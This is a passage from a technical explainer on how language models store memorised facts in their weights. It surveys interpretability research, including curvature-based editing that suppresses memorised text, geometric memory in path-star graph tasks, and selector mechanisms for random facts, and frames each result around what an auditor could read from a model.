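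In pure memorisation, no macrofeature available before the lookup helps with the answer. If one did, the network could make informed guesses about new examples, and the task would not be pure memorisation. The intermediate steps can therefore contain only irrelevant macrofeatures, such as the first name, and arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, and so on, with no pattern that extends to new athletes.

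Someone could still write down that neuron's output for every athlete. Doing this for all the neurons gives a complete and exact description of the lookup, in which each neuron is a table and the network adds the tables up. But with 50,000 neurons and 1,500 athletes, the tables have 75 million entries, while a list of the athletes and their sports has 1,500 lines. Any network with a finite set of inputs can be described this way. If the network generalises, a shorter description may also exist, but the team argues that for pure memorisation the table is the only one.

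This argument is strong, but largely because of its definition. It rules out meaningful intermediate steps, but not every kind of order in the weights. The team suggests, for example, that each neuron might be only weakly predictive, while their combined outputs give a reliable answer. They don't know how to search theories of this kind efficiently, because whenever one fails, many similar ones remain to be tested. They also doubt that finding the right theory would be much use without meaningful intermediate steps. As an alternative, they consider tracing the model's answers back to its training data, which might explain why it gives those answers but not how it produces them.

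It is also unclear whether many real facts are purely memorised. The post describes a middle category, memorisation with rules of thumb. For example, English plurals usually take an "s", but a learner has to memorise "children". Two sets of facts can also be correlated, so that storing them together takes less space than storing them separately. Even the athletes are not a pure case, because the last token of a name predicts the sport better than chance. In such cases an auditor might find the rule, but would still need a list of the exceptions.

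The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan gave a harder example in a comment on the series. Language models can often recite canary strings, which are random strings put in documents to detect whether a model has trained on them. Because the strings are random, no part of one helps to predict the rest. In Chan's worst case, a model hashes its input and looks up the result, so there are no interesting features to recover. Chan hoped that auditors might still recognise the parts of a model that *use* facts, even if they could never explain how it stores them.

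The team similarly suggests treating the early layers as a closed box and studying the hidden state that comes out. Researchers already treat token embeddings this way, as a table whose contents they study without explaining where they came from. This is a reasonable compromise for an auditor, who can use a probe to read an athlete's sport without understanding the five layers. But someone still has to run the model on every name and check the facts one at a time. The team also concedes that without understanding the lookup, it might be hard to verify that one has found every fact the layers add, which is the auditor's fourth question, what the examination missed. Their partial answer is to measure how much of the model's performance the known facts account for.

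### Separating memorised material from the rest

Even if an auditor can't explain how a model looks up memorised facts, it would still help to know which parts of the weights hold them. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found a way to separate those parts from the rest, at least roughly. Their method uses the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights shift slightly in a given direction.

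Earlier researchers had found that the curvature is high around a single memorised example, because a small change to the right weights ruins the memory. Merullo and colleagues averaged over many examples and found the opposite. If one direction in the weights matters to only one example in a million, with a curvature of 100, and another matters to all of them, with a curvature of 1, their average curvatures are 0.0001 and 1. Directions that only a few examples use therefore look almost flat on average, even if they are sharp for those few.

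A large model has far too many weights for anyone to calculate the curvature in every direction, so Merullo and colleagues used a standard approximation called K-FAC. It works on one weight matrix *W* at a time:

1. Run the model on a large sample of text, about 20 million tokens in this case. Record the vectors that enter the matrix, and the gradients at its output, which measure how the loss would respond to a change there.
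2. Find the main directions among the inputs, *v*ⱼ, and among the gradients, *u*ᵢ. Each comes with a strength, μⱼ or λᵢ.
3. Rewrite the matrix as a sum of components, one for each pair of directions. A component reads from *v*ⱼ and writes to *u*ᵢ, and its size is *u*ᵢᵀ*Wv*ⱼ. Its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and set the others to zero.

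They tried this on OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, which let them find passages it had memorised. Keeping 60 percent of the curvature in parts of three MLP layers nearly stopped the model from reciting these passages. Given the first 64 tokens of a memorised passage, the original model reproduced the next 48 without error 99.9 percent of the time, and the edited model did so 3.4 percent of the time. On a separate set of famous quotations, exact recitation fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent. A rival method, which learns from examples of what to forget, did about as well on passages like those it had trained on, but the model could still recite 60 percent of the quotations.

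The edit had very different effects on other abilities:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model was somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, a standard measure of prediction difficulty, rose from 19.0 to 22.8. Still, it could usually answer factual questions when the text contained the answer, but was worse at answering them from memory, which is good evidence that the edit mainly affected recall.

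In one arithmetic problem, the edited model correctly worked out, in the same words as the original model, that three cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but then added them up to 220 instead of 260.

The results form a continuum from recitation to reasoning, with no clear division between memorised and structured knowledge, and different facts fall at different points along it. Accuracy on relations that appear often in text, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by as much as 78 percent. The ordering by frequency is approximate, because Merullo and colleagues took it from an earlier model with different training data. If it holds, an auditor should worry most about rare facts, which test questions are also least likely to cover.

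Merullo and colleagues also ran a cleaner test on an image classifier. They knew what it had memorised because they gave 10 percent of the training images random labels, which it could only learn by heart. The network repeated 81.6 percent of these labels before the edit and 3.5 percent afterwards. The share of mislabelled images it classified correctly rose from 10.5 to 66.5 percent, so it had evidently learned the general rule as well, but the memorised labels had been overriding it. An auditor who finds a correct rule inside a model therefore can't assume that the model always follows it.

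However, low curvature is an unreliable sign of lookup storage. It shows that few examples use a direction, but a precise mechanism can also be rarely used. For example, the adder that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B is shared structure, but most text contains nothing to add. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the components they removed could be such sophisticated structure. They also needed some known memorised passages to decide which layers to edit.

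The method also doesn't find individual facts. According to *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a summary by Goodfire, where the researchers work, large collections of memorised examples share a region of the curvature spectrum even if they don't share a particular layer or attention head. That could help an auditor decide which kinds of answer to check one by one, but it wouldn't reveal the answers themselves.

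### Reading facts from the weights

Several groups have since tried to read MLP weights more directly. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, give the table description a precise mathematical form. They prove that, given enough examples, an MLP layer is exactly equal to a sum with one term per example:

MLP(*z*) = (1/*F*) Σᵢ *y*ᵢ *K*(*x*ᵢ, *z*)

Here *F* is the number of examples, *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ are the layer's input and output for example *i*, and *K* measures how strongly a new input *z* retrieves that example. When someone asks about one fact, the others interfere somewhat, and the answer is right as long as the correct term outweighs that interference. An auditor could in principle calculate which facts are most likely to be confused with one another.

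The theorem covers layers that calculate as well as layers that memorise, so being able to write a layer as a table is no evidence that it works like one. The theorem also applies only if there are at least as many examples as neurons in the layer, and 1,500 athletes would not be enough for a layer of 10,000. Garcia and colleagues used the idea to build fact-storing layers by formula instead of by training. Their best ones need six to ten times as many weights as trained layers to hold the same number of facts, so trained layers must use a more efficient arrangement that nobody has yet been able to write down. Their results also apply only to single-layer transformers.

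A table can also be completely spurious. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a small language model into simple parts, only a few of which should matter for any one input. They point out that someone could cheat, without looking inside the model, by inventing a separate part for every training example and tuning it to give the model's answer. These parts would reproduce the model's output on all the training data but would be useless for new inputs.

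To exclude such cases, Bushnaq and colleagues require that the parts an input doesn't need can be removed in any combination without changing the output, even one chosen to do the most damage. Their decomposition only partly meets this standard. It holds up fairly well against a short search for damaging combinations, but a longer search finds some that change the output drastically. They tested it on behaviours that follow rules, such as closing brackets and choosing gendered pronouns, so we don't yet know how it would handle a list of athletes.

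Another method, from *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026), labels neurons using the words that their weights promote. Most neurons mix several concepts, so the method searches for nearby directions that each favour a small set of words very strongly. It finds these directions without running the model, but uses example texts to write the descriptions. The researchers then check whether new text that fits a description activates the neuron more than other text does. In two models, 46 to 71 percent of the descriptions passed, compared with 17 to 25 percent of random ones. This is progress in explaining what neurons respond to, but a label such as "baseball" doesn't show which players the model associates with the sport.

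Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, comes closer to reading an association by naming both what activates a neuron and what the neuron then promotes. Using only the weights, the method recovers about 59 percent of the eight tokens that activate a neuron most strongly, but it is unreliable further down the list. About three quarters of what drives a neuron has no name in the model's vocabulary. Adding an association was easier. Oskin used a single spare neuron to add one the model didn't have, which moved the intended word from 578th to first among the model's predictions and raised its loss on other text by only a quarter of one percent. A transformer can therefore hold a fact in one readable place, even if training doesn't normally put it there. The method doesn't yet work on Pythia, the model in the athlete study, because it assumes that each MLP's input includes the output of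 the attention layer just before it, whereas Pythia runs the two in parallel.

*Weight Oracles* (October 2026) describes training a language model to take the weights of a tiny transformer as input and work out its answers. The tiny transformers had memorised random pairings of tokens and classes. At first the larger model found a shortcut that ignored the MLP weights and was right 45 percent of the time. After its trainers broke the calculation into steps, it reached 99 percent on transformers it had never seen. But it did this by carrying out the small network's calculation for a given input, which an auditor can do with less compute by running the network, and which still yields only one fact at a time.

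An auditor also needs to find facts that nobody thought to ask about. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) notes that earlier studies of knowledge in weights typically start from a fact or behaviour the researchers already know. The Google DeepMind team also chose the athletes and the three sports before looking inside the model. The 2026 paper instead breaks down the weights of the whole model without choosing a target first, and follows how one MLP layer of GPT-2 small turns some features of the text into others. So far it has explained how the layer handles broad subjects such as news, but it has not produced a list of what the model has stored about particular people in the news.

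## Memorised graphs whose learned vectors reveal the whole graph

Recalling athletes' sports is close to pure memorisation, and the Google DeepMind team argued that a network doing pure memorisation has no meaningful intermediate steps to find. But the memorised facts might still be arranged in an orderly way in the weights. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found such an arrangement in networks that had memorised links between arbitrary labels. The positions of the learned vectors reflected how the links fitted together, even though nothing in the training data stated this.

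In a summary for general readers, Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare this to an atlas. A model that has learned only which countries border each other gives each country a location, so a reader can also see how to get from one to another.

### The path-star task

A graph is a set of nodes, with edges joining some pairs of them. In a path-star graph, many separate paths of equal length start from one root, and each ends in a leaf. The node labels are arbitrary, so a model cannot guess any edge from the others.

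The models trained on two kinds of example. In edge examples, the prompt is a node and the answer is one of its neighbours. These covered every edge in both directions, which the larger graphs needed because of the reversal curse. Models with this problem learn a fact in one direction but tend to fail in the other. In path examples, the prompt is a leaf and the answer is the path from the root to that leaf. In the strictest version, the models trained only on the first step of this path, choosing the right neighbour of the root.

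The training examples included paths to 75 percent of the leaves, and the test used paths to the rest. The models had seen every edge of each test path, but never the whole path. Each test path shared only the root with any training path.

Transformers trained from scratch on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes predicted the right first step for as many as 100 percent of the unseen leaves. In a graph with 10,000 paths, random guessing would be right once in 10,000 tries. Mamba, a sequence model that doesn't use attention, also succeeded.

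This is surprising because the task is adapted from one that Bachmann and Nagarajan designed to defeat models of this kind. In their version, the prompt lists the edges of a new graph each time. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues repeated it with 20 or fewer paths, transformers did no better than chance.

### Why chained lookup should fail

If a model has memorised the graph by lookup, its score for node *v* as a neighbour of node *u* is, in the simplest case:

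score(*u*, *v*) = Φ(*u*)ᵀ *W* Φ(*v*)

Here Φ(*u*) is the vector for node *u*, and *W* is a weight matrix. The vectors are arbitrary and nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of any two different vectors is about zero. *W* is the sum of Φ(*u*)Φ(*v*)ᵀ over all edges, so the score is high if *u* and *v* share an edge and close to zero if they don't.

To find the first step towards a leaf, a model with this kind of memory has to look up each preceding node in turn, from the leaf back to the root's neighbour, before it produces its first word of output. A person with a list of edges would find this easy, but Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that gradient descent, the usual training method, should find it very hard to learn. Gradient descent improves a network through small changes that each reduce the error, but one wrong lookup usually leads to the wrong final node, even if the other lookups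 are right. If there were ten possible operations at each of six stages, only one of the million combinations might work, and the errors from the others would not show which one it was.

This argument is plausible but not proven. Existing proofs typically show only that some function in a large class is hard to learn, which leaves open whether this particular one is. As a partial check, Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the embeddings at random values, so that the model couldn't arrange them, and trained the rest of the model as before. The model hadn't learned the task after 50,000 passes through the training data.

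### Replacing the chain with one comparison

In geometric memory, the score reflects how close two nodes are in the graph, and the simplest version drops *W*:

score(*u*, *v*) = Φ(*u*) · Φ(*v*)

If all the nodes on a path have similar vectors, the model only has to find the neighbour of the root whose vector is most similar to the leaf's. This single comparison replaces the difficult chain of lookups needed to retrace the path from the leaf.

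The trained models do have vectors like this. Noroozizadeh and colleagues compared each leaf's vector with those of the root's neighbours and found it was most similar to that of the neighbour on the leaf's own path. This was true even for paths the models had never seen from end to end.

### How edges determine positions

A small example shows how a list of edges can yield this arrangement. A root R has two paths leading from it, A1–A2–A3 and B1–B2–B3. The adjacency matrix has a 1 for each pair of nodes that share an edge and a 0 for every other pair. The row for the leaf A3 has a single 1, under A2. It has a 0 under both A1 and B1, so the row alone does not show which of them is on the path from R to A3.

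An eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number to each node in a special way. If we replace every node's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers, all the numbers simply get multiplied by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. The two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are:

| Eigenvalue | A3 | A2 | A1 | R | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
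| 1.41 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 |

For example, in the second row the numbers for A1's neighbours, A2 and R, add up to 1, which is 1.41 times A1's own number, 0.71. The first row measures how central a node is. The second separates the two paths, with positive numbers on one and negative on the other.

Now use the two rows as coordinates, so that each node has a vector of two numbers. We scale each row by the square root of a quarter of its eigenvalue, because the squares in each row add up to 4. Multiplying the vector for A3 by the others gives:

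| Score with A3 | A2 | A1 | R | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacency matrix | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two eigenvectors | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.18 | −0.01 | −0.13 | −0.11 |

A1 now scores much higher than B1, so the first step towards A3 is clear, although A1 and A3 share no edge. The edges already implied this information. All seven eigenvectors would exactly reproduce the adjacency matrix, in which A1 and B1 both score zero. Keeping only the top two brings out the graph's overall shape.

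The top eigenvectors describe the graph's overall shape because they matter most over long distances. Multiplying the adjacency matrix by itself counts the two-step routes between nodes, and further multiplications count longer routes. Each multiplication scales every eigenvector's contribution by its eigenvalue. Over six steps, the contribution of the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.85 grows about fortyfold, while that of one with eigenvalue 0.77 shrinks to about a fifth.

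The example also shows that the geometry makes real edges harder to distinguish from absent ones. The score for the real edge between A3 and A2 has fallen from 1 to 0.38, barely above the 0.34 for A3 and A1, which share no edge. A small error in the vectors could reverse the order, and the model would then output an edge that doesn't exist.

A graph with 10,000 paths needs more than two coordinates. The models had 384 or 784, too few to make every path's direction exactly perpendicular to all the others. But a space with that many dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so the paths can still be well separated.

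### Explanations that don't work

Both kinds of memory fit the training data, so fitting the data doesn't explain why the networks learn a geometry. Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested several other natural explanations and rejected them all.

The geometry also appeared in models trained on edges alone, so the networks did not need path examples to organise their vectors this way. When the researchers then trained these models on first steps, their accuracy on unseen paths was briefly high and then collapsed.

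Limited capacity doesn't explain the geometry either. Earlier theoretical work suggests that a layer with vectors of about 400 numbers can store roughly 400² = 160,000 associations, more than the large graphs required. On small graphs, the researchers also froze the embeddings and changed nothing else, and the networks memorised every edge by lookup. The same networks learned a geometry when the embeddings could change.

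The geometry is also no easier to learn than a lookup table. On a tiny path-star graph, a wide network with frozen embeddings learned a working lookup table in two training steps, while a geometry took about 100 steps to form. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two-step result used a high learning rate at which no geometry formed. Even so, lookup clearly comes first, and the networks later replace it, at least in part, with a geometry that takes longer to learn.

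The geometry isn't always shorter than a table of edges. By the researchers' rough formulas, a table for 10,000 paths of six nodes each takes about 16 bits per node, or 32 if it stores every edge in both directions, while a geometry takes about 34. The first premise concerns facts that follow from a shared structure, which here include the relations between distant nodes but not the edges themselves.

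The result is still good evidence for the fourth premise, since structure appeared without anyone trying to produce it, but such structure isn't guaranteed. In one experiment on a small ring of nodes, a network that started with small random embeddings learned a geometry, while one that started with larger embeddings and a low learning rate learned pure lookup. Higher learning rates and weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, pushed networks towards geometry. As with the group-operation networks, two models with the same design and training data can differ in what an auditor will find inside.

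### What a simpler network adds

To study the geometry in a network that could not use a lookup table instead, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a simple version of Node2Vec, a method for turning the nodes of a graph into vectors. This version has no layer between its input and output vectors, so it has no matrix *W* to hold a table and has to store the edges in the vectors themselves.

Its geometries were much cleaner than those of the transformers, and its vectors lined up with the top eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix related to the adjacency matrix that also accounts for how many neighbours each node has. This preference for the top eigenvectors is called spectral bias. Earlier explanations assumed that the vectors had too few coordinates to hold everything, or that training penalised large weights or included examples with distant nodes. None of these applied here. The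 vectors had 100 coordinates, far more than the number of nodes, but the network used only two of them for a ring or a grid.

The researchers give a partial explanation of how this happens. Each training step changes the matrix of all the vectors, *V*, by:

Δ*V* = η*CV*

Here η is the learning rate and *C* measures the gap between each node's real neighbours and the network's predictions. Each eigenvector of *C* has its own part in *V*, and a training step multiplies that part by 1 + ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue. Early in training the eigenvalues are zero or negative, so most parts shrink, and those with the most negative eigenvalues shrink fastest. If η is 0.1, a part with eigenvalue −0.1 keeps 82 percent of its size after 20 steps, while one with eigenvalue −2 keeps about 1 percent. The eigenvalues rise towards zero as training continues, and the largest reach it first, so their parts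 stop shrinking and remain in *V*.

This account depends on the eigenvectors staying the same throughout training, which the researchers observed but couldn't explain. It also doesn't explain why deeper networks tend to learn geometry rather than lookup. The researchers suspect that a transformer's geometry is messier because it is mixed with lookup, and that changes to training could make it cleaner. If so, developers might be able to make models easier to audit, but nobody has shown this for a language model.

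### What an auditor could read from the vectors

A graph of 50,000 nodes has about 1.25 billion pairs of nodes. If a model stored the graph as a lookup table, an auditor who wanted to know which nodes belong to the same path would have to extract the edges and trace the paths. The auditor could instead find this from the 50,000 node vectors alone if they had a clean geometry. The auditor could also find relations that no training example stated, which is the sort of knowledge most likely to be missed by asking the model questions.

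The vectors can be hard to read. Some networks learned a zigzag, in which neighbours are far apart and nodes two steps apart are close together. The zigzag comes from eigenvectors with large negative eigenvalues, whose entries alternate in sign from one node to the next. These eigenvectors help the network because a simple geometry gives every node a high score with itself, which is wrong if no node has an edge to itself. The zigzag is still a structure, and the global arrangement may still be present in other directions, but an auditor who looked only at distances would misjudge which nodes are neighbours.

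Noroozizadeh and colleagues also warn that drawing high-dimensional vectors in three dimensions can make their arrangement look global when each vector is related only to its immediate neighbours. Conversely, a table of similarities can look purely local even when global information is present. They combined several tests. In one, they removed the parts of the network that could act as a lookup table and checked whether the network still ranked real neighbours first. That test was feasible because the network had three layers, but they don't know how to separate the two kinds of memory in a deep network.

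A language model might therefore store the exact edges in a table and only the rough layout in its vectors. It might also be harder to change one fact without disturbing others, because the vectors depend on one another.

### When structure produces false facts

In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that correct inferences and some invented facts come from the same mechanism. They trained five language models on facts about made-up people. The training data gave two facts about some people, such as where they live and what language they speak, and only the first fact about the rest. They then tested whether the models would infer the missing fact.

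If everyone in the training data who lives in Paris speaks French, it is reasonable to infer that Raul, who lives in Paris, speaks French too. But the researchers also used arbitrary pairings, in which, for example, everyone who lived in a certain place wrote code in Java. The models often made these inferences as well. The table below gives the average rank of the answer that fits the pattern among ten candidates, where 0 means that the model ranked it first:

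| Pairing | Best of five models | Worst of five models |
|---|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19 | 4.55 |
| Country and programming language | 0.15 | 3.63 |
| Sport and music | 0.17 | 1.28 |
| Profession and colour | 0.82 | 1.84 |

Only five of the ten candidates were the right kind of answer, so a model that picked randomly among those five would average 2. Some of the results for arbitrary pairings are therefore close to guessing, or worse. But the best ones are nearly as good as those for real languages, and as few as four examples per pairing were enough. The pattern held for every person in the training data, so only what the models had learned earlier could have indicated that where someone lives has nothing to do with whether they program in Java.

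Huang and colleagues traced the effect to how the weights are divided up. They compared two versions of a one-layer transformer, one with two separate matrices that the network multiplies together and one with a single matrix in their place. Both versions can represent the same functions, and both learned all the training facts, but only the one with separate matrices inferred the missing facts.

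They prove that the difference comes from what gradient descent minimises in each case. With a single matrix, it favours solutions with the smallest sum of squared entries. An entry that isn't needed to fit the training examples stays at zero, so the network has no basis for an inference. With two matrices, it favours a small nuclear norm, which is roughly the total strength of the independent patterns in the matrix. Reusing an existing pattern adds less to this norm than making an exception, so the network infers that a new person who shares one fact with a group also shares the group's other fact. In this simplified model, the right inference scores higher than every alternative by at least √(*a*/*b*) or 1, whichever is smaller, where *a* is the number of people per group with both facts and *b* the number with only one. This margin is positive even if *a* is 1.

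The geometry in the path-star models can't have quite the same cause because, as Noroozizadeh and colleagues point out, a network that trains on every edge has no missing entries to fill in. But an auditor faces a similar problem. The structure in the weights looks the same whether the pattern behind it is real or accidental, so the auditor has to compare it with the world.

Knowing which inferences the training facts determine would help auditors. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, gives an exact test for a simple kind of network. Each entity has a position and each relation is a fixed movement, so "B is north of A" means that adding the "north" movement to A's position gives B's position. If the towns in the "north-east" examples never appear in the "north" or "east" examples, the network can fit all the facts perfectly without its "north-east" movement being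 equal to "north" plus "east".

Rydel writes the training facts as a matrix and finds the directions in which the vectors can move while every fact still holds. If the rule changes along any of these directions, the facts don't determine it, and more training on the same facts won't help. In the experiments, adding one fact that connected the two groups raised accuracy on unseen combinations to between 77 and 100 percent, depending on the depth of the network. Without it, accuracy was between 3 and 11 percent. An auditor could use the matrix test to separate conclusions that the training data support from accidents of training, but would need a complete list of the training facts and a network this simple.

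### Evidence from natural language

Noroozizadeh and colleagues worked with abstract symbols, mostly on one shape of graph, and with small to medium-sized models. On graphs in which every path keeps branching, the models did better than chance, but much worse when the test paths didn't overlap with the training paths. They say it is far from obvious that the findings extend to natural language, where names consist of several tokens and texts express the same relation in many ways.

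Studies of whether language models can combine facts they have memorised give mixed results. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested models on questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" without letting them write out their reasoning. The models knew each fact separately, but they combined two from memory only 37 to 64 percent of the time, and four or more facts at most 12 percent of the time. When the facts were in the prompt, they combined two every time. This is the reverse of the path-star result, where models succeed with a memorised graph and fail with one in the prompt.

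In a more controlled test, reported in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. The models answered questions about single facts with 97 percent accuracy, but almost never correctly answered questions that combined facts, such as when someone's friend was born. Adding examples of combined facts to the training text raised accuracy to as much as 78 percent on new questions about the people in those examples. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 percent in all nine formats the researchers tried. The path-star models, by contrast, learned from some paths and succeeded on others.

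*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) suggests that how a model learned its facts matters. It reports that models couldn't combine two invented facts they had learned through additional training, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a natural one. Larger models have also improved. According to *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of questions that combine two facts and 34 percent of those that combine three, while Opus 4 answered 31 and 7 percent.

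None of these studies directly tests whether a model has such a geometry. A model could answer a two-step question with two lookups, and a model with a good geometry could still fail, because the closeness of a film's vector to a year's doesn't show that the director was born that year. But the failures show that the reasoning a geometry made easy in path-star graphs is still unreliable for ordinary facts.

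The geometry is also most useful for facts that connect to each other. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider the lookup picture sufficient for disjoint facts, which include capitals. But embeddings can hold more of these facts than the lookup picture implies. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained networks on completely random facts. They found that the subjects' vectors contained the answers and that a small MLP selected the right one for each question.

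## Arbitrary facts read by one reusable mechanism

Random facts are a hard test for the argument, because a network can only memorise them. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on such facts, using *N* subjects and *R* relations. Each relation randomly assigned every subject a different answer. All relations drew on the same pool of answers, so the right answer for one relation was usually wrong for another. The networks still learned a uniform way of reading the facts, which an auditor can check separately from the facts themselves.

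### How the selector works

Ravfogel and colleagues begin with a network designed by hand. Suppose there are 1,000 people, and each person's mentor, rival and neighbour are among the same 1,000. Each person gets a code of 60 numbers, each either 1 or −1. The dot product of a code with itself is 60, and the codes can be chosen so that the dot product of any two different codes is at most 45.

Ann's embedding consists of her mentor's code, her rival's code and her neighbour's code, followed by a zero. The embedding for "rival" is all zeros except for the last number, which is 2 because rival is relation number 2. Attention adds the two embeddings together, and the MLP then has to keep the rival's block and delete the others:

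1. For each block, it calculates a penalty *p*, which is twice the difference between the block's number and the relation's number. Here the penalties are 2, 0 and 2.
2. It replaces every number *v* in the block with max(*v* − *p*, 0) − max(−*v* − *p*, 0). If *p* is 0, the result is *v*. If *p* is 2 or more, the result is 0, because *v* is only ever 1 or −1.
3. It adds the blocks together, which leaves only the rival's code. The network answers with the person whose code matches best.

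None of these steps depends on who Ann's rival is. The same MLP would work for any other set of mentors, rivals and neighbours.

The general theorem is that embeddings of 6*R* log₂ *N* + 1 numbers are enough, with an MLP whose width grows in proportion to *R* log *N*. That is about 180 numbers for the 1,000 people, and doubling the number of people adds only six numbers per relation. Ravfogel and colleagues also describe a version in which attention heads do the selecting, so an auditor couldn't assume the selector is in the MLP.

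### Where lookup puts the facts

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, study the opposite arrangement. They fix all the embeddings at random values, reasoning that a large network uses its embeddings for many purposes and can't arrange them to suit one memory. The embeddings therefore contain no facts. The MLP receives the sum of the subject and relation vectors and has to produce the answer's vector from its own weights. They prove that this works if the number of MLP weights grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. Attention weights can store the facts instead, and in the networks they trained, more weights of one kind could make up for fewer of the other.

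Lookup storage can be perfectly readable if the model has enough neurons. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) constructs an MLP with three neurons for every pair of subject and answer, which a person could read like a table. But with 1,000 people and 1,000 possible answers, it would need three million neurons. The compact version from Nichani and colleagues adds all the facts together as overlapping patterns in the same weights, so no fact is stored in a separate place. This compression is the main reason lookup storage is hard to read.

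Ravfogel and colleagues' construction is compact and readable because the embeddings themselves form the table of facts, with a row for each subject and a block for each relation. They call this geometric memory, but when the facts are random it is still a list. Its main advantage for an auditor is that every entry has a known location.

### What the trained networks learned

Training might not produce anything like this construction, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained networks on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. In a control group, they froze the subjects' embeddings at random values and trained the rest of the network as usual.

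With learned embeddings of 128 numbers, the networks memorised everything, even with 16 relations. The control networks needed 512 numbers. The construction would have used 1,153, so the trained arrangement was much more compact. Another experiment used eight relations and increased the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768. With learned embeddings, the embedding size needed for 95 percent accuracy grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects. In the control networks, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects if the MLP stayed the same size.

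They then checked whether the embeddings contained the answers. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from subjects' embeddings to the answers' vectors using some of the subjects, and tested it on the others. The map was nearly perfect whenever the network had enough capacity. Because the facts were random, it must have read the new answers from the embeddings rather than inferring them from the old ones. In the control networks, the same readout did no better than chance, because training could not store anything in their embeddings.

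An answer can be readable without the network using it. To test whether the networks used the answers, the researchers changed a subject's vector by the smallest amount that should replace its answer for one relation. The networks mostly gave the new answer for that relation and kept their old answers for the others. This worked best when the researchers used only the strongest directions in each linear map, and they report the best setting for each network. The trained layout is therefore probably less tidy than one with separate blocks.

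In the most convincing test, Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained network and generated a new random set of facts to replace all the old ones. They used the linear maps to calculate embeddings that would encode the new facts, then swapped these in for the originals. If the MLP had stored the original facts, it should have answered only about one in 4,096 new questions correctly. Instead, it achieved what they describe as substantial accuracy without retraining, while the control networks stayed near chance. This is good evidence that the embeddings stored the answers and the MLP had learned to select them.

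When the embeddings were too small, the networks' wrong answers tended to match the right subject but the wrong relation, like naming Ann's mentor when asked for her rival. A network with 48 numbers per embedding and 16 relations answered 59 percent of questions correctly, and 84 percent of its errors were of this kind. The share would be 0.4 percent if errors were random, and it was 39 percent in a control network with similar accuracy. An auditor who found many such mistakes would have reason to suspect the selector before the stored facts.

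### Chained questions

Answering "Who is the mentor of Ann's rival?" takes two steps. Ann's embedding encodes that her rival is Carla, but Carla's mentor is encoded in Carla's embedding, which isn't part of the input. Ravfogel and colleagues describe two ways for a network to answer anyway without writing down any reasoning. It can have a lookup table in each layer's MLP and use one layer per step. Or Ann's embedding can contain the answer to every chain that starts from her, which takes *R*ᵏ codes for chains of *k* steps.

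If the network writes down "Carla" before continuing, it needs neither of these. Carla's name becomes part of the input and brings her embedding with it, so the same selector can perform the next step. For four-step questions about 2,048 subjects and 16 relations, the formulas in their proofs give roughly these sizes:

| Method | Layers | Numbers per embedding | MLP neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
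| No written steps, facts in the MLPs | 4 | 24 | 33,000 |
| No written steps, all chains in the embedding | 4 | 721,000 | 721,000 |
| Written steps | 1 | 200 | 200 |

They also prove that if a network without written steps has small embeddings, its other weights must hold an amount of information that grows in proportion to *N* log *N*. That requirement disappears only when each embedding has room for all *R*ᵏ chains. For embedding sizes in between, they suspect the true requirement is higher than their bound.

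In their experiments, networks with embeddings of 256 numbers answered chained questions almost perfectly when they wrote down the steps, even with four steps and 16 relations. Without written steps, accuracy fell sharply as the number of steps and relations grew. In the tests with written steps, the researchers supplied the correct intermediate answers, but in one four-step case they checked, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point when the network had to use its own.

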